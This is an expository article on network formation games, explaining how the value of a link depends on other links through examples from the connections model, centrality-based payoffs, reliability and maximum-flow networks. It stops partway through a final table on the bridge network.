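# Strategic complements and substitutes in network formation: why the value of a link depends on the rest of the network

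## Networks, stable links and strategic complements: the background

A network formation game is a model in which people, firms or countries choose their own connections, and each one's payoff depends on the whole network. Economists have used such games to study friendships, joint research and the flow of information inside firms. The value of a connection in these games usually depends on the rest of the network. Adding another connection elsewhere can raise or lower that value, and whether it raises or lowers it can depend on what other connections exist.

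People choose their connections, and this matters in practice. *Games on Endogenous Networks* (2021), a paper on how people choose friends and behaviour together, cites a case among college freshmen. Researchers had observed beneficial spillovers when freshmen were randomly assigned to groups. But in deliberately designed groups, low-skilled and high-skilled freshmen did not become friends, and the spillovers did not appear.

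Ana, Ben and Carla work at three different firms and pass on news of job openings. Keeping up a friendship takes time from each friend. If Ben is also friends with Carla, part of Carla's news reaches Ana through Ben, so Ana has more reason to keep up with Ben than if he knew nobody else.

Call the players 1, 2, 3 and so on. A link between players i and j is written ij, and a network g is the set of links that exist. Links here have no direction and no strength: a link is there or it is not. Three players have three possible links and so eight possible networks; five players already have 1,024. Write uᵢ(g) for player i's payoff in network g, g + ij for the network with link ij present, and g − ij for the network without it. The marginal value of link ij to player i is then

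mᵢ(ij, g) = uᵢ(g + ij) − uᵢ(g − ij),

her payoff with the link minus her payoff without it, while the rest of the network stays as it is.

### The connections model

The best-known payoff of this kind comes from Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*. In their connections model a player benefits from everyone she can reach, less so the further away they are, and pays only for her own links. In the symmetric version, where all players are equally valuable and all links cost the same,

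uᵢ(g) = Σ d^t(i,j) − c·nᵢ(g), summing over all players j other than i.

Here t(i,j) is the number of links on the shortest path from i to j, nᵢ(g) is the number of links player i has, c is the cost of a link to each of the two players it joins, and d is a number between 0 and 1. A player gets d from each neighbour, d² from each player two links away, and nothing from players no path connects them to.

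In the path Ana–Ben–Carla, g = {12, 23}, with d = 0.6 and c = 0.3, Ana has one neighbour and one contact at two steps, so she gets 0.6 + 0.36 − 0.3 = 0.66, as does Carla. Ben has two neighbours, so c is subtracted twice and he gets 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. Without her link to Ben, Ana would reach nobody and get 0, so the link's marginal value to her is 0.66. If Ben had no other neighbour, its marginal value to her would be 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

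### Who has to agree to a link

Jackson and Wolinsky's rule is mutual consent. A link forms only if both players want it, and either of them can end it alone. From this rule they derived a test that a lasting network ought to pass. A network g is pairwise stable if

- for every link ij in g, both mᵢ(ij, g) ≥ 0 and mⱼ(ij, g) ≥ 0, so that nobody gains by cutting one link;
- for every missing link ij, mᵢ(ij, g) > 0 implies mⱼ(ij, g) < 0, so that no pair would add theirs.

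The second condition settles ties in favour of the link: if one player gains and the other is indifferent, they form it.

The path is stable. Each link has a marginal value of 0.3 to Ben and 0.66 to Ana or Carla, so no one wants to cut one. A link between Ana and Carla would give each of them first-hand news worth 0.6 in place of second-hand news worth 0.36. That gain of 0.24 is less than the link's cost of 0.3, so neither wants to add it.

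The lecture notes *Evolution of Networks* (2008) contain a less obvious case. Five players stand in a ring, with d = 0.5 and c = 0.55, so a link costs more than the direct benefit of reaching the neighbour. Each player gets 0.4. Cutting a link would reduce the payoff of the two players it joins to 0.3875, because each would be further from some of the others. Every link in the ring has a marginal value of 0.0125 to each of the players it joins, whereas the same link between two otherwise isolated players would be worth −0.05 to each. Adding a link across the ring would reduce the payoff of the two players it joins to 0.1. The ring is therefore pairwise stable, although no two of its members would have formed a link by themselves.

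Pairwise stability does not describe how a network formed, and Jackson and Wolinsky themselves call it a relatively weak notion. It considers changes to only one link at a time. A player might gain by dropping several links together even though dropping any one of them would hurt her. Or, as *Evolution of Networks* points out, two players might want to form a link only if they could drop old links at the same time.

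An alternative is to use an ordinary game, such as the one Roger Myerson proposed in 1991. Every player independently lists the people she wants links with, and a link forms between each pair who have named each other. A Nash equilibrium is a set of lists from which no player gains by changing hers alone. The empty network is always an equilibrium outcome, because if nobody names anybody, a player who names someone still forms no link, however much both would profit from it. *Building social networks under consent* (2019) still calls Myerson's game "the most natural, straightforward and convincing non-cooperative model" of formation by mutual consent, but concedes that its relative failure led Jackson and Wolinsky to a different approach.

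Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç (2008), in *Pairwise-stability and Nash equilibria in network formation*, study pairwise Nash stable networks, which are pairwise stable and also the outcome of a Nash equilibrium of Myerson's game. In such a network, no unlinked pair gains by adding a link. No player gains by cutting any group of her links either, since a player in Myerson's game can remove any number of names from her list at once. Suppose a player with two links gets 1 if she keeps both, 0 if she keeps only one and 2 if she keeps neither. She gains by cutting both links but not by cutting just one, so the network may be pairwise stable but is not pairwise Nash stable.

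Some connections need only one willing party. Ana can read Ben's newsletter without asking him. Bala and Goyal (2000), in *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*, let any player start a link with any other. The player who starts it bears the whole cost and gains access, in part and after some delay, to what the other player obtains through his own links. Because nobody can refuse a link, two players never stay unlinked just because each is waiting for the other to name them, so plain Nash equilibrium is a usable test of which networks are stable. The resulting networks have simple shapes, such as a wheel or a star (one player in the middle with links to all the others).

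### Complements and substitutes, first between firms

Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced the terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" in a 1985 article on competition between a few large firms. They studied how a firm's move in one market can change its costs in a second market, and so change how its competitors behave there. Whether that helps or hurts the firm depends on how the competitors respond to more aggressive play, meaning a lower price or a higher quantity. The choices are strategic complements if more aggressive play by one firm raises the others' marginal profit from playing more aggressively, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that marginal profit.

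Prices are the standard example of strategic complements and quantities of strategic substitutes, and Neary (2026) also uses both in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*. To see why quantities are substitutes, suppose two firms with no costs sell the same good at a price of 10 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are their quantities. Firm 1 earns q₁(10 − q₁ − q₂), and its marginal profit, the extra profit per small increase in q₁, is 10 − 2q₁ − q₂. Each unit that firm 2 adds lowers this marginal profit by one. If firm 2 goes from 2 units to 4, firm 1's best quantity falls from 4 to 3.

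Now let the firms set prices for similar but not identical goods, with firm 1 selling 10 − 2p₁ + p₂ units. Its marginal profit from raising its price is 10 − 4p₁ + p₂, which increases with firm 2's price. If firm 2 raises its price from 2 to 6, firm 1's best price rises from 3 to 4.

However, one has to calculate from the payoffs whether firms' choices are strategic complements or substitutes; knowing whether they set prices or quantities is not enough. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), the working paper that preceded the article, noted that either kind of competition can arise with either variable. Price competition with linear demand gives complements, but so can quantity competition when demand has constant elasticity (a one per cent rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage).

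### From prices to links

A link is a yes-or-no choice, so there is no small increase to consider. The remedy is to take a difference twice. Neary does this for general two-action games: first the gain to a player from switching to the higher action, then the change in that gain when a neighbour switches. For links, take a network g that contains neither ij nor kl. The interaction of the two links for player i is

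[uᵢ(g + ij + kl) − uᵢ(g + kl)] − [uᵢ(g + ij) − uᵢ(g)].

The first bracket is the marginal value of ij when kl is present, and the second is its marginal value when kl is absent. If the result is positive, the links are complements for this player at this network; if it is negative, they are substitutes. Swapping the two links doesn't change the result, but it can differ between players. On the path with d = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the interaction between links 12 and 23 is 0.66 − 0 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.36 for Ana and 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0 = 0 for Ben.

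Ben owns both of those links and Ana only one, and the literature has separate terms for the two situations. *Convexity and Complementarity in Network Formation* (Hellmann, 2009) defines a payoff as convex in own links if a player's further links never lower her marginal value of a given link, and concave if they never raise it. A payoff has strategic complements if links added between other players never lower a player's marginal value of her own link, and strategic substitutes if they never raise it. Each property must hold at every network, so it fails if the interaction between one pair of links has the wrong sign in a single network.

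Some payoffs do meet the demand. Hellmann takes one from Goyal and Joshi in which players produce a public good and can collaborate to lower their production costs. Once everyone has chosen the best output, player i's marginal value of a new link with j works out at

4.5 + nᵢ + 2nⱼ − c,

where nᵢ and nⱼ count the links the two already have. Each further link of i's own adds 1, so the payoff is convex in own links. Each link that j has with somebody else adds 2, and links between players other than i and j add nothing, so it also has strategic complements.

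The original papers do not use the labels uniformly. Hellmann quotes a definition by Bloch and Jackson under which a payoff is "convex in own current links" if any group of a player's existing links is worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate marginal values. Suppose a player gets 0 with no links, 3 with one and 4 with two. A player with two links loses 1 by removing either link and 4 by removing both. Since 4 exceeds 1 + 1, the payoff counts as convex under this definition, although the second link adds less than the first. Hellmann proves that the two definitions are equivalent if the labels in one of them are reversed.

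Under either name, that inequality makes the two stability notions equivalent. Suppose payoffs are concave in own links and no player gains by cutting a single link. Then each of a player's links has a marginal value of at least zero to her. Any group of her links is worth at least the sum of these values, so she cannot gain by cutting the group either. Every pairwise stable network is therefore also pairwise Nash stable. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç show that the two sets of networks also coincide under a weaker condition, and that the connections model satisfies it.

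Supermodularity is the general mathematical term for the absence of negative interactions: more of one choice never makes another less attractive. A payoff is supermodular in links if, for every network g and every two links ij and kl outside it,

uᵢ(g + ij + kl) − uᵢ(g + kl) ≥ uᵢ(g + ij) − uᵢ(g).

If the inequality is reversed, the payoff is submodular. Convexity in own links and strategic complements together imply the original inequality whenever at least one of the two links belongs to player i. They don't imply it for two links between other players. How two such links interact can affect player i's payoff, but not which links she wants.

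An externality changes the level of a player's payoff, while an interaction changes her incentive to form a link, and the two can have opposite signs. This happens in Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model, where researchers split their time equally among their projects. A project between i and j gives i a payoff of 1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ + 1/(nᵢnⱼ), where nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of projects each has. If Ana and Ben work only with each other, Ana gets 3. If Ben takes on a second project with Carla, Ana's payoff drops to 2. Suppose Dev, who has no projects, offers to work with Ana. If Ben works only with Ana, accepting raises her payoff from 3 to 4, a gain of 1. If Ben also works with Carla, accepting raises it from 2 to 3.25, a gain of 1.25. Ben's project with Carla therefore makes Ana worse off but increases her incentive to work with Dev.

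## How a third link turns complements into substitutes

On the path Ana–Ben–Carla in the connections model, the link between Ben and Carla made Ana's link with Ben more valuable to her. But if Ana is also linked to Carla, the link between Ben and Carla makes her link with Ben less valuable.

### Three players

Ana is player 1, Ben player 2 and Carla player 3. Let a neighbour be worth d = 0.8, so that d² = 0.64, and let a link cost c = 0.5. What link 12 is worth to Ana depends on which of the other two links exist:

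| Other links present | Ana's payoff without 12 | Ana's payoff with 12 | Marginal value of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 23 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 13 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 13 and 23 | 0.94 | 0.60 | −0.34 |

If Ben knows Carla and Ana knows neither, a link with Ben brings Ana news from both, worth 0.8 + 0.64, at a cost of 0.5. If Ana already knows Carla, who knows Ben, she gets Ben's news second-hand, which is worth 0.64 to her. A link with Ben would raise that to 0.8, a gain of 0.16 for the same cost.

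The interaction of links 12 and 23 for Ana is therefore 0.94 − 0.30 = 0.64 when 13 is absent, and −0.34 − 0.30 = −0.64 when 13 is present. In symbols, these values are d² and −d². The cost c drops out because Ana pays it for link 12 whether or not 23 exists. Adding 13 switches the sign for every d between 0 and 1, whatever the cost.

The general version of Jackson and Wolinsky's model lets some players be more valuable than others, which helps to show where the two amounts come from. If Ben is worth w₂ to Ana and Carla is worth w₃, the interaction between links 12 and 23 is d²w₃ without link 13 and −d²w₂ with it. Without link 13, 23 extends what 12 reaches, because Ana gets to Carla through Ben. With link 13, Ana is already linked to Carla, and 23 opens another route to Ben, which duplicates what 12 provides. The gain and the loss are therefore the same size only if Ben and Carla are equally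 valuable to Ana.

The switch also doesn't require benefits to fall geometrically with distance. Jackson and Wolinsky point out that any non-increasing function f of distance can replace the powers of d, including one that drops to zero beyond friends of friends. The two interactions are then f(2) and −f(2), so the sign switches whenever a friend of a friend has positive value.

The interaction of Ana's own two links, 12 and 13, in her payoff is never positive. It is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 without link 23 and −0.34 − 0.94 = −1.28 with it. Buechel and Hellmann (2012), in *Under-connected and over-connected networks*, prove the general result that the connections model is concave in own links for any number of players, even if values and costs differ from pair to pair. They also observe that other players' links never lower a player's payoff in this model, since a new link elsewhere can only shorten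 her paths. If Ana is linked with both Ben and Carla, a link between those two leaves her payoff at 0.60 but removes her reason to keep her link with Ben.

Hellmann's 2009 paper gives the connections model as an example where a link becomes less valuable to a player because of both the player's own other links and other players' links. The proofs cited there cover only the player's own links, and the interaction of +0.64 between links 12 and 23 is a counterexample to the claim about other players' links.

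### Four players and the signs of marginal values

Whether a network is stable depends only on the signs of marginal values, so a payoff whose interactions switch might still be tractable if those signs followed a regular pattern. *On the existence and uniqueness of pairwise stable networks* (Hellmann, 2013) introduced ordinal conditions of this kind. A payoff has ordinal strategic complements if a link that a player wants stays wanted when other players add links among themselves. It has ordinal strategic substitutes if a link she doesn't want stays unwanted when they do. Hellmann later used ordinal strategic complements in *Pairwise Stable Networks in Homogeneous Societies with Weak Link Externalities* as one of the weakest available assumptions about how links affect each other.

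With three players, each condition fails at some costs. Ordinal complements fail whenever c lies between d − d² and d, as in the table above, where adding link 23 lowers the value of another link from 0.30 to −0.34. Ordinal substitutes fail when c lies between d and d + d², because Ana then wants a link with Ben only if he is linked to Carla. Apart from the borderline case c = d, no cost makes both fail.

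A fourth player is enough to make both fail at once. Let Dev be player 4, keep d = 0.8 and raise c to 1.

- Ana is linked with Carla and nobody else has a link. A link with Ben would bring her 0.8 and cost 1, so it is worth −0.2.
- Ben links with Dev. A link with Ben would now bring Ana 0.8 + 0.64, so it is worth 0.44.
- Carla links with Dev too. Ana now reaches Carla in one step, Dev in two and Ben in three, all through her single link with Carla. A link with Ben would bring him from three steps to one, which raises his value to her from d³ = 0.512 to 0.8, and it would bring Dev no closer. The link is worth 0.288 − 1 = −0.712.

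Ana's own links never changed. She began to want a link she had not wanted once Ben and Dev were linked, which cannot happen under ordinal substitutes. The link between Carla and Dev then made her stop wanting it, which cannot happen under ordinal complements. The three marginal values are d − c, d + d² − c and d − d³ − c, so their signs follow the same pattern at any cost between d and d + d², here between 0.8 and 1.44. Results that rely on either ordinal condition therefore do not apply to the connections model at these costs.

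### Structure values

Betancourt (2025), in *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation*, uses a decomposition that explains all of these numbers in the same way. It splits a player's payoff into amounts that each belong to a particular set of links, or structure, and that she receives only when every link in the set is present. Write Vᵢ(S) for the value of structure S to player i. Then

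uᵢ(g) = Σ Vᵢ(S), summing over all sets of links S contained in g.

For every payoff there is exactly one set of values that makes this true, and a formula recovers them from the payoffs:

Vᵢ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) uᵢ(T), summing over all sets of links T contained in S.

Here |S| and |T| are the numbers of links in S and T. The formula adds the payoff of each subset missing an even number of the links in S and subtracts the payoff of each subset missing an odd number. Betancourt studies directed links, but this lemma is a standard result about functions of subsets (Möbius inversion) and also holds for undirected links.

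If the empty network has a payoff of zero, the value of a single link is the payoff from that link alone. The value of a pair of links is uᵢ({ij, kl}) − uᵢ({ij}) − uᵢ({kl}) + uᵢ(∅), which is their interaction when no other link exists. The value of a structure of three links is how much adding the third link changes the interaction between the other two.

Adding link ij to a network completes every structure that contains ij and otherwise consists of links already there. The marginal value of ij is the sum of the values of those structures. Now take a network g that contains neither ij nor kl, and compare the marginal value of ij with and without kl. Structures that contain ij but not kl appear in both sums and cancel, which leaves

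interaction of ij and kl = Σ Vᵢ(S), summing over all S contained in g + ij + kl that contain both ij and kl.

For Ana in the three-player connections model, the values are:

| Set of links | Ana's payoff if these are all the links | Value of the structure to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | d − c | d − c |
| 13 | d − c | d − c |
| 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 12, 13 | 2d − 2c | 0 |
| 12, 23 | d + d² − c | d² |
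| 13, 23 | d + d² − c | d² |
| 12, 13, 23 | 2d − 2c | −2d² |

The paths {12, 23} and {13, 23} are each worth d² because Ana can reach Carla through the first and Ben through the second. In the triangle she reaches both directly and neither path is useful, so the triangle's value of −2d² cancels the two amounts. Links 12 and 23 occur together only in the path {12, 23} and the triangle. Their interaction is d² without link 13, when only the path counts, and d² − 2d² = −d² with it, when the triangle counts as well.

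The four-player case works the same way. Once Carla and Dev are linked, a link between Ana and Ben would close a ring of four. The ring's value to Ana is −d² − 2d³, because it makes redundant one of her two routes to Dev and her three-step routes to Ben through Carla and to Carla through Ben. Links 12 (Ana–Ben) and 34 (Carla–Dev) also occur together in the path Ana–Ben–Dev–Carla, which is worth d³. When 13 and 24 are present, the interaction between 12 and 34 is therefore d³ − d² − 2d³ = −1.152, which equals the fall in link 12's value to Ana from 0.44 to −0.712.

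The formula also implies that a switch is impossible if no structure of more than two links has any value, because the interaction of any given pair of links is then the same in every network. In one of Betancourt's examples, a firm pays c for each offer to trade that it makes and earns v from each offer that the other firm returns. Only single offers and returned pairs have a value, so two firms' offers to each other have an interaction of v whatever the other firms do. A switch is also impossible with Goyal and Joshi's public-good payoff, where each further link changes a marginal value by a fixed 1 or 2.

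If every structure of two or more links has a value of zero or more, no interaction is ever negative. Interactions can also all stay positive when one structure has a negative value. Suppose that among three links each pair is worth 1 to a player and the set of all three is worth −0.5. Each pair then has an interaction of 1 without the third link and 0.5 with it, so the links remain complements. The sign switches only if the larger structures outweigh the smaller ones, as the triangle does in the connections model.

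Structures that contain none of Ana's links don't affect her choices. If she enjoyed seeing Ben and Carla get along and attached a value of 5 to the structure {23}, her payoff would rise whenever they were linked, but the marginal values of her own links wouldn't change. Betancourt proves that, in general, two payoffs give a player the same incentives exactly when they assign the same values to the structures in which she takes part.

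The decomposition rearranges a payoff without simplifying it, because a payoff has as many structure values as there are networks (1,024 for five players). The decomposition saves work only if most of these values are zero or many are equal. Betancourt therefore considers payoffs built from a few recurring patterns. He also uses structure values to identify the games that have a potential function, a single function that captures every player's incentives.

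### Counting walks instead of people

In the connections model Ana gains from Ben once, however many routes lead to him. Arieli, Correia-da-Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks*, study payoffs in which every route counts. A walk is a sequence of players in which each is linked to the next, and the same player may appear in it several times. A player's benefit is

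a₁ × (number of walks of length 1 that start from her) + a₂ × (number of walks of length 2) + …,

where a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … > 0, so longer walks never count for more than shorter ones. The weights have to shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite. From this benefit the player subtracts c for every link that she pays for.

A short lemma shows that links never duplicate each other under such a payoff. Pick a walk, and let I(g) be 1 if network g contains all of its links and 0 if not. For any two networks g and h, with g ∪ h the links found in at least one of them and g ∩ h the links found in both,

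I(g ∪ h) + I(g ∩ h) ≥ I(g) + I(h).

If neither network contains the walk, the right-hand side is 0. If exactly one contains it, so does the union. If both contain it, every link of the walk is in both networks, so the union and the intersection also contain it and each side is 2. When g is a network plus the link ij, and h is the same network plus the link kl, this inequality is the definition of supermodularity. It still holds after summing over walks with positive weights and subtracting a constant cost per link.

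The same inequality fails when we measure whether one person can reach another. Let R(g) be 1 if some path in g connects Ana with Carla, and 0 otherwise. The network {13} connects them and so does {12, 23}, so the right-hand side is 2. The union of the two networks also connects them, but the intersection is empty, so the left-hand side is 1. A payoff that depends only on the number of people reached does not rise when a second path to the same person is added.

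Each walk's weight counts toward the structure made up of the links it uses. Every structure of two or more links therefore has a value of at least zero, and the interaction of two links is the total weight of the walks that use both. Katz–Bonacich centrality, a common measure of this type, gives a walk of length k a weight of δ^k for some small δ. With δ = 0.25, a single link between Ana and Ben (link 12) gives Ana one walk of each length, back and forth, with a total weight of 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Before costs, link 12 is worth 0.33 to Ana on its own, 0.43 when link 23 is present, 0.38 when link 13 is present and 0.57 when both are. The interaction of links 12 and 23 is about 0.10 without link 13 and 0.19 with it. The third link therefore doubles the interaction, whereas in the connections model it reverses the sign.

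The appropriate payoff depends on what players get from their links. Arieli and colleagues suggest a player who passes on an opportunity and profits from each successful transmission, even one that brings the message back to her, rather than from each distinct recipient. That is hard to believe of job news, since hearing about the same vacancy twice is hardly better than hearing about it once. Their other motivation, a model by Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, is more persuasive. In that model, linked players choose how much effort to make, and each one's effort raises the return on her neighbours' effort. If Ana works harder, so does Ben, which gives Ana a reason to work harder still. Here, walks that return to their starting point represent a real effect, and equilibrium efforts are proportional to Katz–Bonacich centrality.

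The argument also depends on each walk having a fixed weight. Arieli and colleagues contrast their payoffs with PageRank, Google's measure for ranking web pages, which divides a player's influence among all her links. Under PageRank, each link Ben adds lowers the weight of the walks that already run through him, so a new link no longer only adds positive terms.

### Two offers for one link

Arieli and colleagues prove that a player's payoff is supermodular in the set of links she offers to pay for, with everyone else's offers held fixed. This is narrower than their statement that "the game is supermodular". In their game, one offer is enough to form a link, and if both players offer, both pay.

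Two offers for the same link are therefore substitutes. With δ = 0.25 and c = 0.2, and no other links, Ana's offer to pay for a link with Ben is worth 0.33 − 0.2 = 0.13 to her if he makes no offer. If he makes one, the link exists anyway and her offer is worth −0.2. The interaction of the two offers is −0.33, equal in size to the link's whole benefit, so offers for a more valuable link are stronger substitutes.

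The proof can't extend to both players because it relies on the links that two plans have in common being the links that their common offers produce. This holds when the plans cover one player's offers, but it can fail when they cover both players' offers. Suppose only Ana offers in one plan and only Ben offers in the other. Both plans produce link 12, but they have no offer in common, and a link needs at least one offer.

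If a link needs the consent of both players, a second offer is never redundant. For that setting, Hellmann proves in the paper on homogeneous societies that payoffs based on Katz–Bonacich centrality are convex in own links and have strategic complements. The result holds when a player's benefit is any increasing and convex function of her centrality, such as its square. Without convexity it can fail. If Ana's benefit were the square root of the total weight of her walks, then with δ = 0.25 her first link would be worth 0.58 before costs, and a second link, to a player with no other links, would be worth only 0.27. Her own links would again be substitutes, even though no walk duplicates another.

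## When the shape of the network fixes the sign: series, parallel and bridge connections

In the connections model, a third link can turn two complements into substitutes. With some other payoffs, the positions of two links alone determine the sign of their interaction. Much of the work on this comes from operations research and reliability engineering, where the payoff is for the network as a whole and depends on how well it connects two endpoints, s and t.

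### Series and parallel links

Suppose a message has to get from s to t over links that fail at random, independently of each other. Two links are in series if they lie one after the other on the only route. If they work with probabilities p and q, the message arrives with probability pq. Two links are in parallel if each joins s to t by itself. The message then gets lost only if both fail, so it arrives with probability

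1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq.

If two links work independently with probabilities p and q, a series connection works with probability pq, which rises at the rate q as p increases. Improving one link is therefore worth more when the other is more reliable, so the links are complements. A parallel connection works with probability p + q − pq, which rises at the rate 1 − q. Improving one link is then worth less when the other is more reliable, so the links are substitutes.

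Hong and Lie (1993), in *Joint reliability-importance of two edges in an undirected network*, introduced a measure of this effect for any two links. Let R be the probability that the network connects s and t. The joint reliability importance of two links is the rate at which an improvement in one changes the benefit of improving the other, that is, the mixed second derivative of R. With independent failures, as Dewan and Jain write in *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems*, it equals

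R(1,1) − R(1,0) − R(0,1) + R(0,0).

Here 1 stands for a link that is certain to work and 0 for one that is certain to fail, while all other links keep their own probabilities. The expression is the interaction of the two links, averaged over whether the others work or fail. It equals 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for two links in series and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for two links in parallel.

Dewan and Jain calculate the interaction between components in chains where some stages are single components and others are groups of components in parallel. Two components are substitutes if they belong to the same parallel group, and complements otherwise.

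The signs are also fixed in larger series-parallel networks, which are built up from single links by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. The sign for any two links depends on the step that first put them into the same piece. They are complements if that step joined two pieces end to end and substitutes if it joined them side by side. Later steps can change how much the piece matters to the whole network, but they can't reverse the sign, because making one piece more reliable never makes the whole less reliable.

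### How much a network can carry

Lloyd Shapley studied a different measure of a network's value, its maximum flow, which is the largest amount that can pass from s to t when each link has a limited capacity. *On Network Flow Functions* (1959), a RAND Corporation memorandum that became a journal article in 1961, found that any two arcs (one-way links) consistently either help or hinder each other.

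Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism Design in Max-Flows*, restate the result exactly. Let F(x, y) be the maximum flow when the two arcs have capacities x and y. For any given pair, the double difference

F(x + a, y + b) − F(x + a, y) − F(x, y + b) + F(x, y)

is either never negative or never positive, whatever the starting capacities x and y and the positive increases a and b. The layout, the endpoints and the capacities of all other arcs stay fixed. Huang and colleagues add that the sign may change when those other capacities do.

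The bridge network has five links: s–a, s–b, a–b, a–t and b–t. In this example, flow can cross a–b in either direction, and a–t has a capacity of 2. The table gives the maximum flow with a–b closed and with a–b open at a capacity of 1.

| Capacities of s–b and b–t | Capacity of s–a | Flow with a–b closed | Flow with a–b open | Gain from opening a–b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
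| 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

When b–t has more capacity than s–b, node b can send on more than it receives from s. Link a–b can then carry a's surplus to b, but this is useful only if s–a brings in a surplus, so s–a and a–b are complements. When s–b has more capacity than b–t, the surplus is at b, and a–b carries it to a. It then takes up capacity on a–t that flow from s–a could use, so s–a and a–b are substitutes. Whatever the capacities of the links, comparing s–b with b–t is enough to determine the sign for this pair.

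Huang and colleagues call a pair of arcs constant complements or constant substitutes if no change in the other capacities can reverse the sign of their interaction. Arcs in series are constant complements and arcs in parallel are constant substitutes. If each arc has an owner and the owners divide the revenue by the Shapley value, an owner's share never falls when a constant complement of her arc gains capacity, and never rises when a constant substitute does. The Shapley value pays each owner the average of what her arc adds to the possible coalitions.

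### Cycles and directions

Gale and Politof (1981), in *Substitutes and complements in network flow problems*, developed a criterion for whether two arcs are complements or substitutes, based on the layout of the network. Granot and Veinott (1985), in *Substitutes, Complements and Ripples in Network Flows*, extended the analysis to sets of arcs. They consider the cheapest way to meet a fixed demand at every node, and use simple cycles, which are closed routes that visit no node twice and may run along an arc or against it. Two arcs are complements if every simple cycle through both runs along both or against both, and substitutes if every such cycle runs along one and against the other.

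Whatever flows into a node must flow out again or meet the demand there, so when demands are fixed, any change in the flow must run round closed cycles. When an arc gains capacity and an extra unit of flow goes round a cycle through it, any other arc on that cycle carries more if the cycle follows that arc's direction and less if the cycle runs against it. Arcs that have no simple cycle in common do not affect each other. Adding a return arc from t to s extends this to maximum flow, because it makes every route from s to t part of a cycle. Two arcs in series then share a cycle that follows the direction of both, while the cycle through two parallel arcs follows one and runs against the other.

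Granot and Veinott list the cases in which a pair is sure to have a sign:

- The two arcs meet at a node.
- They lie on a common face of a planar graph, meaning a network drawn without crossings, in which a face is a region bounded by links.
- They belong to a series-parallel graph, a case that Dirac and Duffin had already settled.

When two arcs share a node, a simple cycle that contains both passes through that node only once, so it must go directly from one arc to the other. The cycle therefore orients the arcs the same way if one enters the node and the other leaves it, and opposite ways if both enter or both leave.

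Links s–a and a–b also meet at a node, but their sign changed in the table because a–b is a two-way link, so it counts as two arcs, one in each direction. This makes no difference in a series-parallel network, where all routes from s to t that use a link cross it in the same direction. *A Combinatorial Characterization of Immunity to the Strong Braess Paradox* (2026), a paper on networks in which an extra road can slow traffic down, uses this property and notes that it can fail in other networks. It fails in the bridge, where the route s–a–b–t crosses the middle link from a to b and the route s–b–a–t crosses it from b to a.

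Links s–a and b–t share no node, and the cycle criterion doesn't determine whether they are complements or substitutes. This is because, with the return arc in place, the cycle s–a–b–t–s crosses b–t towards t, while the cycle s–a–t–b–s crosses it away from t. For maximum flow between fixed endpoints, Zhou, Jiang and Shen (2026) prove in *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction* that a weaker test is enough, which checks only paths that do not pass through s or t on the way. The cycle s–a–t–b–s passes through t, so it is excluded. Only the path s–a–b–t remains, so s–a and b–t are complements at all capacities.

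Zhou and colleagues study how much damage an attacker does by reducing the capacities of several arcs. Their result also applies to adding capacity, because reversing both choices doesn't change the sign of their interaction. Their test is also necessary, so if a pair of arcs fails it, no single sign holds at all capacities.

### The bridge with unreliable links

The same two links, s–a and b–t, can be either complements or substitutes when the network's value is the probability of getting a message through. Suppose each of the other three links works with probability p.

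- If s–a and b–t both work, any one of the other three links completes a route, so R(1,1) = 1 − (1 − p)³.
- If only s–a works, the message has to reach t over a–t, so R(1,0) = p.
- If only b–t works, the message has to leave s over s–b, so R(0,1) = p.
- If neither works, the only route is s–b–a–t, so R(0,0) = p³.

The joint reliability importance is therefore

1 − (1 − p)³ − 2p + p³ = p − 3p² + 2p³ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

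The two links are complements if p is below 1/2 and substitutes if it is above. At p = 0.25 the value is about 0.09, and at p = 0.75 it is about −0.09.

The other three links can be in eight different states, and the interaction is zero in six of them. If a–b works and s–b and a–t fail, which has probability p(1 − p)², then s–a and b–t lie in series on the only possible route, and their interaction is 1. If s–b and a–t work and a–b fails, which has probability p²(1 − p), then s–a and b–t belong to two parallel routes, s–a–t and s–b–t, and their interaction is −1. The expected interaction is the first probability minus the second, or p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). If the three links had different probabilities of working, its sign would again depend on which of these two states is more likely.

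The same pair of links are never substitutes for maximum flow, because two parallel routes can carry twice as much as one. If all capacities are 1, the interaction in the parallel state is 0. It is −1 for delivering a message, which only needs to arrive once, so a second working route adds nothing.

### Extra cycles and alternating signs

Reliability engineers have their own name for structure values, the amounts that arise only when a given set of links is present in full. If the payoff is 1 when the working links connect s to t and 0 otherwise, the value of a set of links A is its signed domination, δ(A). Huseby, in *Signed Domination of Oriented Matroid Systems*, gives the classical formula for one-way links:

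δ(A) = (−1)^(|A| − v(A) + 1).

Here |A| is the number of links in A, and v(A) is the number of nodes they touch. The formula applies if A consists entirely of routes from s to t and contains no directed loop. All other sets have a value of 0.

The exponent is the number of independent cycles in A, ignoring the directions of the links. A single route has no cycle and a value of +1. Two separate routes form one cycle, and their union has a value of −1. When both routes work, each contributes 1, but the message arrives only once, so the −1 corrects the double count. With more routes the corrections overlap, and a set with two independent cycles has a value of +1 to compensate. Each further cycle switches the sign again. The triangle in the connections model has a negative value for a similar reason.

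For the bridge, these values lead to the same result as the four cases. The structures that contain both s–a and b–t are:

| Structure | Independent cycles | Value | Probability that its other links work |
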